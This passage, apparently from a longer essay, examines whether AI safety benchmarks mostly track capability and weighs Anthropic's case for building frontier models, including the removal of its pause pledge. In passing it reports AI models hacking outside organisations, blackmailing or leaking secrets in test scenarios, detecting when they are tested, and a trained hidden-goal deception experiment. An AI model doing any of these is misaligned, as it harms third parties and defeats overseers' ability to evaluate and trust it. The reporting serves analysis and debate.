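where n is the number of models. With five models, the bottom of the fraction is 120. The table gives invented scores, with each model's rank in brackets, counting from the lowest. The score on the weapons test is the percentage of dangerous questions that the model gets wrong.

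| Model | Capability | Truthfulness test | Manipulation test | Weapons test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 (1) | 30 (1) | 62 (3) | 70 (5) |
| Birch | 50 (2) | 45 (3) | 55 (1) | 66 (4) |
| Cedar | 60 (3) | 42 (2) | 70 (5) | 58 (3) |
| Elm | 70 (4) | 60 (4) | 58 (2) | 49 (2) |
| Oak | 80 (5) | 75 (5) | 64 (4) | 40 (1) |
| Correlation with capability | | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1 |

On the truthfulness test, only Birch and Cedar are out of order, by one place each. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the manipulation test, they add up to 14, so ρ = 0.3.

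Suppose Ash's developer releases one of two successors, each scoring 50 on truthfulness, up from Ash's 30. Ash Large was trained for longer, which raised its capability to 60. A straight line fitted through the original five models predicts a truthfulness score of about 50 at that capability, so the gain is no more than one would expect from a more capable model. Ash Careful still has a capability of 40, where the line predicts 29, so its 20-point gain over Ash is a safety gain independent of capability. If the developer published only the truthfulness scores, nobody could tell the two successors apart.

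### Results at both ends of the range

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues point out that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Their own capability tests correlate with the combined capability score at between 62% and 90% in chat models. They treat anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

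| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising very capable systems | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Holding a conversation, graded to match human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike across age, sex and race | 33.2% |
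| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half the benchmarks mostly capture general capability. MT-Bench matters for the RLHF debate because it measures roughly what RLHF trains for, which is answers that people like. Its scores also have a 79.8% correlation with training compute, so a developer can expect to raise a model's score just by using more compute.

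A benchmark's name and subject are poor guides to whether it mostly measures capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI measures what the model does. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, contains both kinds of question. Scores on its ambiguous half, where the text does not settle the answer, have a −37.3% correlation with capability. The other half supplies the missing information, so it tests reading comprehension, and its correlation is 76.8%. BBQ includes that half as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result, according to Ren and colleagues.

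### Why hazardous knowledge runs the other way

WMDP is a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Ren and colleagues reversed the usual scoring, so a model's safety score falls with each correct answer. These safety scores correlated with performance on ordinary capability tests at −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity, which means that more capable models generally knew more about these dangerous subjects. If a developer trains a larger model and reports that it is more truthful, the model probably also knows more about pathogens.

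Scaling up a model makes its WMDP score worse, so Ren and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is not prone to safetywashing. But a correlation of −0.88 with capability is as strong as one of +0.88. In the invented example, Ash is the safest model on the weapons test only because it knows the least, and its developer could pass off weakness as caution. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares two real models, noting that an evaluator might reasonably judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because GPT-2 cannot produce weapon designs at all. To earn credit on WMDP, a developer would have to show that its model knows less about weapons than other models of similar capability, for example because that knowledge was removed after training.

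### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Truthfulness benchmarks show why Hendrycks and Mazeika separate accuracy from calibration and honesty. An honest model's statements match what it internally represents as true. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney", it is honest but inaccurate. If it has learned that the capital is Canberra but agrees with a user who insists on Sydney, it is dishonest, and more knowledge would not make it honest.

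TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, does not separate the three. Its scores have an 81.2% correlation with capability, so Ren and colleagues regard it as little more than an accuracy test.

Even researchers who set out to measure calibration can end up measuring accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For a model that always reports the same confidence, it works out as

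Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that reports 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time makes ten times as many mistakes as its confidence implies, but gets a much better score of about 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across chat models answering MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%. The calibration part alone correlated at 20.1%, and at 47.9% and 38.6% on two other sets of questions, so even this measure is not fully independent of accuracy.

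The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, since accuracy then stays roughly constant. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep limiting it to this use. They cite research on how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures, where early measures corrected for general ability but later researchers gradually stopped using them.

"Safetywashing" found no misconception benchmark that measures honesty separately from general capability. It presents its results on sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI as somewhat encouraging, because they suggest that a model can behave worse without knowing less.

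### What comparing models leaves out

All these figures compare finished models, whereas a funder or an ethics committee has to judge research projects. If a new method added 20 points to the truthfulness score of all five invented models, their order and the correlation of 0.9 would not change. A safety method that every developer adopts therefore does not show up in this kind of comparison. All the chat models in the study had gone through some form of instruction tuning, so the correlations cannot show how much that tuning, or the work of the researchers who developed RLHF, contributed to the models' safety.

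The correlation also depends on what developers have chosen to do so far. If Ash Careful replaces Ash in the table, the correlation for truthfulness falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If the richest companies train the most capable models and also pay for the most safety work, safety will rise with capability even where neither causes the other.

A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that misreads drug doses is dangerous today, even if the next one will read them correctly. Ren and colleagues make a narrower argument about priorities. They argue that a property that improves with scale will probably improve without help from safety researchers, who should work on problems that scale won't solve. But scale may not improve a property enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted how well image classifiers detect unusual inputs against their ordinary accuracy. The two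 rise together, but extending the trend to perfect accuracy gives a detection score of about 88%, where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%.

A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a project useful or harmless. A benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero. A team working on an uncorrelated safety problem can still speed up everyone else's research through the software it writes.

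The correlations also depend on which models were tested. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of the same Qwen series, and the main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o. Some of the weaker correlations change sign between base and chat models, such as the one for the ambiguous BBQ questions, which is 30.8% in base models and −37.3% in chat models. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation above 39% or below −39% about one time in twenty, so the results in the middle of the table are much less reliable than those at the two ends.

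### Tests on newer models

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, this time including closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They measured capability by combining MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA's creators had offered it for research on supervising systems more capable than people, but Ren and colleagues had found a 77.7% correlation between its scores and capability.

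In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The benchmark's usual score, F1, correlated with MMLU at 0.76. Specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly labels safe, correlated at only 0.16. So whether R-Judge mostly measures capability depends on which score one uses.

F1 also has a flaw that a capability correlation would not reveal. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

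Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Their first seven models showed an apparent trade-off between R-Judge specificity and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across all 18 models. When they drew sets of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Wang and colleagues found no general rule that more capable models are safer or less safe. In fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets, the more capable models among the first 21 tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. In a larger set of 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty is too great to say that the relationship changed. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Models of similar capability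 from different developers often differed in safety. This would be expected if developers' choices matter, but the study included only a few models from each developer, and the researchers do not claim to have shown a cause.

Their work is limited because they ran each model only once per benchmark, and because MMLU and GPQA test knowledge rather than skill with tools. They call all their analyses exploratory. Their findings do not overturn the 2024 results, most of which concern different benchmarks, but they make it hard to call any benchmark a capability test, or unrelated to capability, without naming the scoring rule and the models. The 2024 paper has also influenced work on the opposite kind of exaggeration. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about what AI can do, cites it as the closest precedent for its method.

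### X-risk sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed a way to examine individual projects in 2022. They wanted researchers to attach an "x-risk sheet" to their safety papers, x-risk being short for existential risk, the risk of a disaster that permanently limits humanity's potential. The questionnaire on reward models described earlier uses the same wording. The sheet has 15 items. The first eight ask how the work would make advanced AI safer and how fragile the result is. The next six ask about the balance with capability:

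- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- How might it speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer?
- Does it advance tasks that capability researchers already work on?
- Does it improve general abilities such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or helpfulness?
- Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well people do at the task?
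- Does any safety gain come along with, or as a result of, other advances in capability?

The last item leaves room for doubts and explanations.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in several sheets as examples. One covers adversarial training, in which developers train an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. The classifier becomes harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures, and training takes more compute, so the capability externality of the original work is, if anything, negative. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that other researchers later used adversarial training to improve language models.

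Another sheet discloses a contribution to capability research that a correlation would miss. Hendrycks, Mazeika and others had built 25 text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in reasonable time, they modified a widely used software library so that GPT-2 generated text more efficiently. The sheet's box for general abilities is unticked, although efficiency is one of the abilities listed there, because similar tools already existed and the change made little difference. Christiano defended RLHF with the same kind of argument, but it is more convincing here because the other tools already existed when the team made its change.

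Critics in an online discussion compared the sheets to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline. They feared that a skilled writer could connect almost any paper to existential risk, and that compulsory sheets would make safetywashing worse by pushing people to make claims about safety when they had nothing to say about it. Someone who worked for Hendrycks replied that researchers already make such claims to funders in conversation, where they can adjust them to the listener, and that a written answer gives critics something specific to challenge. He suggested requiring sheets only for papers that claim to be about safety or that seek safety funding. That would avoid pushing other researchers to make safety claims, but a skilled writer could still exaggerate a paper's relevance, so the sheets only work if reviewers challenge the answers.

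### If useful safety work raises capability

The objection to avoiding all work that improves capability also applies to the correlations and the sheets, because they count against some of the most useful safety research. Supporters of alignment research add that "aimability", meaning how well people can direct a system towards a goal, is different from capability. They see no reason to object to the work if better aim also makes the system more useful.

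Ren and colleagues reply that current alignment benchmarks do not measure aimability separately. If dangerous misunderstandings will persist as models improve, a benchmark whose scores rise steadily with capability does not detect them. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway. The US National Science Foundation has excluded some proposals from safety grants on a similar principle. People who share their view concede that if safety research became impossible without capability gains, there would be more reason to accept those gains.

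The reply succeeds against the developer of Ash Large, who should not call an ordinary capability gain a safety gain, but it is less decisive about which projects to pursue. Suppose a third successor to Ash has a capability of 50, up from 40, and scores 70 on truthfulness. The trend line predicts a truthfulness score of 40, so this model is 30 points above it, compared with 20 for Ash Careful. Hendrycks and Mazeika's basic advice is to improve the balance between safety and capability, which would favour the new model. They also give more cautious advice, to avoid capability externalities altogether, and that would favour Ash Careful. Choosing between the two models requires estimating how much harm ten more points of capability would do, which none of these benchmarks measures.

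## Anthropic's case for building frontier models in order to make AI safe

Since its founding in 2021, Anthropic has had to weigh safety against capability for a whole company. It builds some of the most capable AI models in the world and sells them under the name Claude, and its founders say they do this for the sake of safety. They gave their reasons in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated them on 30 November 2026. The argument has three premises:

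1. Some dangers, and some ways of preventing them, appear only in the most capable models.
2. Other companies will build those models whether or not a careful company does.
3. A careful company among the leaders can raise the others' standards by its example.

Amodei concludes that the total risk from AI can be lower with such a company than without it. The three premises alone do not establish this, because another company at the frontier also makes the others hurry. Amodei acknowledges this, writing that setting an example works best from the lead but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that the safety gained is worth more than the time lost.

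Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and that the company raises it to 24% by speeding up AI development, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. Anthropic's safety work and example must then remove more than a sixth of the 24% for the company to do any net good. Removing a quarter would lower the risk to 18%, but removing only a tenth would leave it at 21.6%, and the world would have been better off without the company. Nobody knows the real numbers, but there is now a record of several years to check the premises against.

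### Dangers that only capable models show

Anthropic gave four reasons for working with large models. The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers need to see how well safety methods work as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them can produce convincing evidence of the danger.

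Later events support this premise. Most of Christiano's follow-up research to RLHF had to wait for models stronger than GPT-3. Anthropic also warned in 2023 that some problems might appear only once AI systems understood their own situation. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said in September 2026 that models now detect when someone is testing them. Researchers could not have studied that problem in a model too weak to detect the test.

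Work at the frontier also creates some of the dangers it is meant to study. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. Anthropic could not have observed this in a much weaker model, but the organisations would not have been hacked if it had not built and tested a stronger one.

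Christiano thinks researchers can study safety with models at their current scale, so they have little reason to push for larger ones. His experience with GPT-3 is evidence against that as a general rule, but it is weaker evidence in 2026, when existing models already recognise tests and break into computer systems. A team can learn a lot about either behaviour without training a successor. Anthropic can reply that the successor may misbehave in new ways, but that will be true of every new model, so the reply would justify building the next one however dangerous the present one was.

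The premise is also a stronger argument for having access to capable models than for building them. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described an experiment by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who was training a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether RLHF would remove the deception. He needed to retrain a capable model, which ordinary chatbot users cannot do, but it is less clear that he needed to work for a company trying to build the best one.

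Amodei himself now wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the access that employees have. This would let independent researchers study frontier models without adding another competitor. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the commitment, which OpenAI matched, but reports that the companies are withholding some access to protect their intellectual property. So for now, the people best able to study the newest models still work for the companies that make them.

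### Whether others would build them anyway

If Anthropic closed, others would soon build similar models. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. But this shows only that someone will build such models, and the danger also depends on how soon and how carefully they do it.

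Anthropic's founders helped start the race that they now give as a reason for taking part. According to Anthropic, members of its founding team worked out the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing and data, and led the training of GPT-3. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, agrees that Anthropic's researchers played a meaningful part in speeding up AI, and cites Amodei's work on the early GPT models. The argument that others will build frontier models anyway can still hold, since the rivals exist whoever inspired them, but it is a poor excuse for the first steps of a race, when it may not yet be true.

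Each company can also cite the others to justify building AI. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accuses Anthropic of "tractability washing", by which he seems to mean making the safety problem look manageable. He argues that if even the company most worried about AI is building it, everyone else has permission to build it too. Rob Miles, who debated Shapira, thinks Anthropic is well placed to handle the safety problem but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Albergotti (2025) reports both views in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*.

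Carlsmith considers a more technical version of this objection. If the AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better by holding back together, perhaps Anthropic should do what it wants the others to do, and stop. He answers that some competitors say they will continue regardless, so Anthropic's restraint would not bring about theirs. This answer is reasonable for those competitors, but not for any that would slow down if Anthropic did. In September 2026 Amodei called for companies and governments to control the pace of AI together, which assumes that at least some rivals can be persuaded. The premise is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, because although others will build frontier models anyway, Anthropic can partly influence how fast they do so.

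### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls the third premise the "Race to the Top", meaning that Anthropic's safety practices can lead other companies to improve theirs. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public supervise the industry. Careful practices also attract good staff, which puts pressure on competitors. Amodei says many recruits joined because of a particular practice, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

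This mechanism is plausible, and it partly answers two objections that the researcher Andy Matuschak raised in *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay. He wrote that the essay did not explain why other laboratories would take notice of Anthropic's safety work, and that it ignored incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate. The 2026 essay explains the pressure on competitors in some detail but has much less on the pressure within Anthropic.

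The evidence for the mechanism is mostly Amodei's own account, and he gives no figures. OpenAI clearly followed Anthropic in promising embedded evaluators. But Anthropic was the second leading laboratory, after OpenAI, to disclose a temporary pause in advanced training during the summer of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Both companies had discovered that their models had attacked outside systems, so the incidents probably contributed more to the pauses than either company's example did.

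Mowshowitz thinks the recruiting story may be unreliable, because a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices. His larger objection is that by competing to build the most powerful AI, Anthropic encourages others to compete on power as well as on safety. He also considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, to justify leading, Anthropic has to show that it adds enough influence, compared with following closely behind, to make up for the extra acceleration.

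### Staying behind the frontier

For a time Anthropic did follow other developers in releasing models. It had the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and used it for research. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally kept its capability research unpublished to avoid speeding up the field. These decisions had a commercial cost, since ChatGPT took the public's attention in the meantime.

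*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique on a forum for effective altruists, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the capability frontier and would release only "second-best" models. The critique says Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that the company described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

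Carlsmith finds at least some evidence that early investors got this impression. If Anthropic made such a commitment and broke it, he thinks that is bad and a reason to trust its other commitments less. But he distinguishes breaking a promise from being sincerely reluctant and later changing course, and he takes the delay in releasing Claude as a sign that Anthropic's reluctance was sincere.

The distinction is fair, though it does not settle whether Anthropic was open about the change. A company may have good reasons to move from following to leading, but it still needed to tell the people who had invested or taken jobs because it planned to follow. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the earlier impression helped Anthropic's reputation among such people. The public 2023 essay contains no promise to stay behind. It says that Anthropic must make every effort to keep its research from accelerating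 dangerous deployments, and also that too much caution would leave careful researchers with outdated models.

### The pledge to pause and its removal

The same essay said that Anthropic would soon commit to building models above a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Later in 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a pledge to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. The policy sorts models into levels inspired by the safety standards of American biological laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, explains that a level 2 model may give instructions for making biological weapons, but not reliably, and in no more detail than an internet search would. A level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge. For such a model, the policy required better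 protection against theft and a way to block dangerous answers. If Anthropic could not provide these at once, it had to use a stopgap such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

In February 2025, shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Competitors were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He held the model back for almost a week of tests, which showed that it was less dangerous than the staff had feared. Amodei called the delay painful, and it shows that the safety staff could get a launch delayed despite commercial pressure.

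Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a fictional scenario about a later crisis at the company, quotes an appendix on what Anthropic must do if it has a lead. The company must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it has used up the lead.

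Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of its competitors and needs five months to make a model safe. Under the old pledge, it would have stopped for all five months. Under the new policy, it has to stop for only two, and can then continue with three months of safety work undone because its competitors have caught up. If it has no lead, it does not have to stop at all.

The second premise can be used to defend the change. If a competitor is about to release something equally dangerous, a pause by Anthropic alone may do little for public safety, and it takes the more careful company out of the race. But commercial pressure is greatest when competitors are close, and the old pledge was most useful as protection against that pressure. If, as the third premise holds, a leading company's example can raise standards, then competitors can also learn from the pledge's removal that they may drop a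 safety commitment once it becomes a commercial disadvantage.

Before version 3.0 appeared, critics complained that Anthropic had quietly loosened earlier versions, for instance by narrowing its protection against theft so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to a model's weights. Carlsmith thought at the time that the changes might be reasonable, but that they showed the limits of relying on a company's voluntary rules as competition intensified.

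### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard first. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the pretraining and reinforcement learning teams and the teams that run the models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

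Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the resulting delays costly. The company had gone public only eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. The pause is some of the best evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the company publicly accepted costly delays just as it acquired many new shareholders. The transfers also change what its most experienced people work on, whatever happens to the schedule.

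Postponing the training run may give everyone else little extra time. The AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Eli Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The estimated delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues, and a model that starts training in January can make up much of the lost time by using whatever the company's researchers discover in the meantime.

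The estimate comes from a model with large uncertainties, and it covers only the delay to capabilities. A hundred experienced engineers might achieve more for safety in those weeks than the delay itself does. Outsiders would need to know what the engineers produced, and whether they stayed in their new jobs after training resumed, to judge that.

### How anyone would know that the strategy had failed

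In 2023, Anthropic described three possible situations. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as RLHF are largely enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a great deal of work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system more intelligent than people, and Anthropic's job is to prove this and raise the alarm. Anthropic said it should act as though it might be in the pessimistic situation until it had enough evidence otherwise.

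That evidence is hard to get, because the pessimistic situation may look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Good behaviour from today's models is therefore weak evidence that the strategy is working. In September 2026 Hubinger, by then head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His statement suggests that Anthropic still lacks the evidence it said it needed to rule out the pessimistic situation, though it does not prove that we are in that situation.

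Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but he does not say what would change his mind. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, has been more specific, though he was speaking only for himself. In an interview quoted in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he would not set a capability threshold. He would continue with any model, however capable, if he had a strong case that it was not trying to take over. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he were unsure what the model wanted, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve, such as persuading governments to regulate or other companies to stop.

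The uncertain case is probably the most likely, and there Karnofsky's rule depends on a political forecast that a company under commercial pressure can easily make in its own favour. Tests chosen in advance would be harder to skew. If outside researchers with good access produced equally useful safety work, Anthropic would have less reason to build frontier models itself. If competitors offered to slow down under outside inspection and Anthropic refused, it could no longer blame them for its pace. If competitors kept matching its capabilities but not its safeguards, the Race to the Top would be failing. Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge is already a partial failure by that last test, because competition lowered Anthropic's own standard.

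Even a company that wanted to stop might find it difficult. A commenter on Carlsmith's post asked whether investors would simply replace Amodei. The answer there was that a special trust controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, but that a large enough majority of voting shareholders could change the trust's structure and then remove him.

### Racing, and the proposal to pause

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in another paper, *Against racing to AGI*, that a race would raise the risk of catastrophe and undermine technical safety research. Suppose a team needs nine months to understand a flaw in a model, and its company trains a new model every six months. The company will replace each model before the team understands its flaw. If competition shortens the interval to four months, the team falls further behind, even if the company doubles its computing budget.

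Amodei could answer that he rejects racing in this sense and cite the November delay as proof. Coxon gave him some support when he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But Coxon expected that pressure to race would eventually force any company to cut corners, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

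The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious. It then wants a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China was set on racing, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely.

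This disagreement depends largely on how long safety research needs. Lifland reads Amodei as thinking that a slowdown within the United States might be enough to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks it would take many years. If researchers need one more year, an American lead of six to twelve months would give them much of that time. If they need ten, no slowdown by one country would be long enough, and an agreement with China becomes necessary. Amodei's case against a pause depends on how much time is required, but he does not give an estimate. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei should state whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone, since fear of authoritarian states would not be a reason to oppose one.

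The proposal to pause also has weaknesses. It relies on American companies and their government to stop while each fears the other side's progress, and on China to see the pause as a sign of seriousness rather than an opportunity. Coxon is fairly hopeful because he thinks the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face made agreements between American companies more likely, but he doubts that the world is on track to prevent a global race.

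### Whether the safety talk is commercial

Some critics think none of these arguments is sincere. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules so that they protect established companies from competition. Others suspect that warnings about extinction are advertising, because they imply that AI is powerful enough to be useful to businesses.

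Scott Alexander replies on his blog Astral Codex Ten that experts with no stake in the large companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Several people have also given up money or senior positions to give the same warning. The heads of the companies held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Alexander adds that the warnings would be an extremely foolish plot to make money.

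This is a convincing answer to the charge that the fear is invented, but it doesn't answer the weaker charge that sincere people have come to favour conclusions they profit from. Shapira accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried and still thinks the company benefits from presenting itself as the one that takes safety seriously. Someone can honestly believe in a danger for ten years and still be biased about whether her own company reduces it, and a survey of academics cannot detect that bias.

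### Why one researcher joined and another left

Two researchers made opposite decisions based on the same facts. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, in late 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic.

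Carlsmith and Coxon agree about a great deal. Carlsmith gives a "double-digit" probability that AI will destroy humanity's future. He thinks that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thinks that medical and economic benefits do not currently justify building it, and that the only acceptable reason to try is that someone else might do it anyway. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to be responsible. He called this a gamble that no one should launch from a private company's chat system, and suggested that the world may need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

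Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thinks the company probably does more good than harm and that he can do something useful there. A frontier company can study the newest models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour and support regulation with unusual credibility. He is wary of relying on such a company to do these things when they would cripple its business. He also concedes that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, and that his own job of improving those instructions does not help with such models.

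He then considers the argument that safety staff at such a company do harm. As a first approximation, he says, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing, so if the company does net harm, she does too. Safety staff may also give the company a reputation it does not deserve, or lose the freedom to criticise it. Anthropic already employs so many people from the safety community that they may all make similar mistakes.

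Amodei's recruiting story strengthens the first of these worries, because if careful practices attract good staff, they also attract capability researchers. Suppose a safety researcher prevents three units of harm a year and a capability researcher causes one. If her work brings in three capability researchers who would otherwise have left AI, her net effect is zero. If they would otherwise have joined a less careful company, her net effect may be positive. Whether safety staff do net harm therefore depends partly on where the capability researchers they attract would otherwise have gone, which is difficult to find out.

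Carlsmith replies that the general rule has exceptions. He knows people doing valuable safety work at companies he trusts less than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there. He arranged to write freely about AI, and Anthropic approves only what he writes about his own work there. He published his doubts because he hoped to stop anyone from treating his arrival as an endorsement. He has no real answer to the concern that safety researchers are concentrated at Anthropic, and says he is mostly accepting that drawback.

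Some readers of Carlsmith's post were not persuaded. One wrote that it reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and thought Carlsmith had neglected the option of opposing the company from outside, such as by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss work outside the companies, but he thinks safety research needs people too, and that a frontier company can also promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger.

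Others asked why he would accept shares, since the person who writes Claude's instructions might one day have to advise against releasing it. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but decided to accept them for now, partly to donate money and partly to provide security for himself and his family, and to reconsider later. One commenter thought owning shares could help inside the company, because an employee who argues for a costly pause is more persuasive if her colleagues know she will lose money too. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to call his warning self-interested, although he still owns shares in OpenAI.

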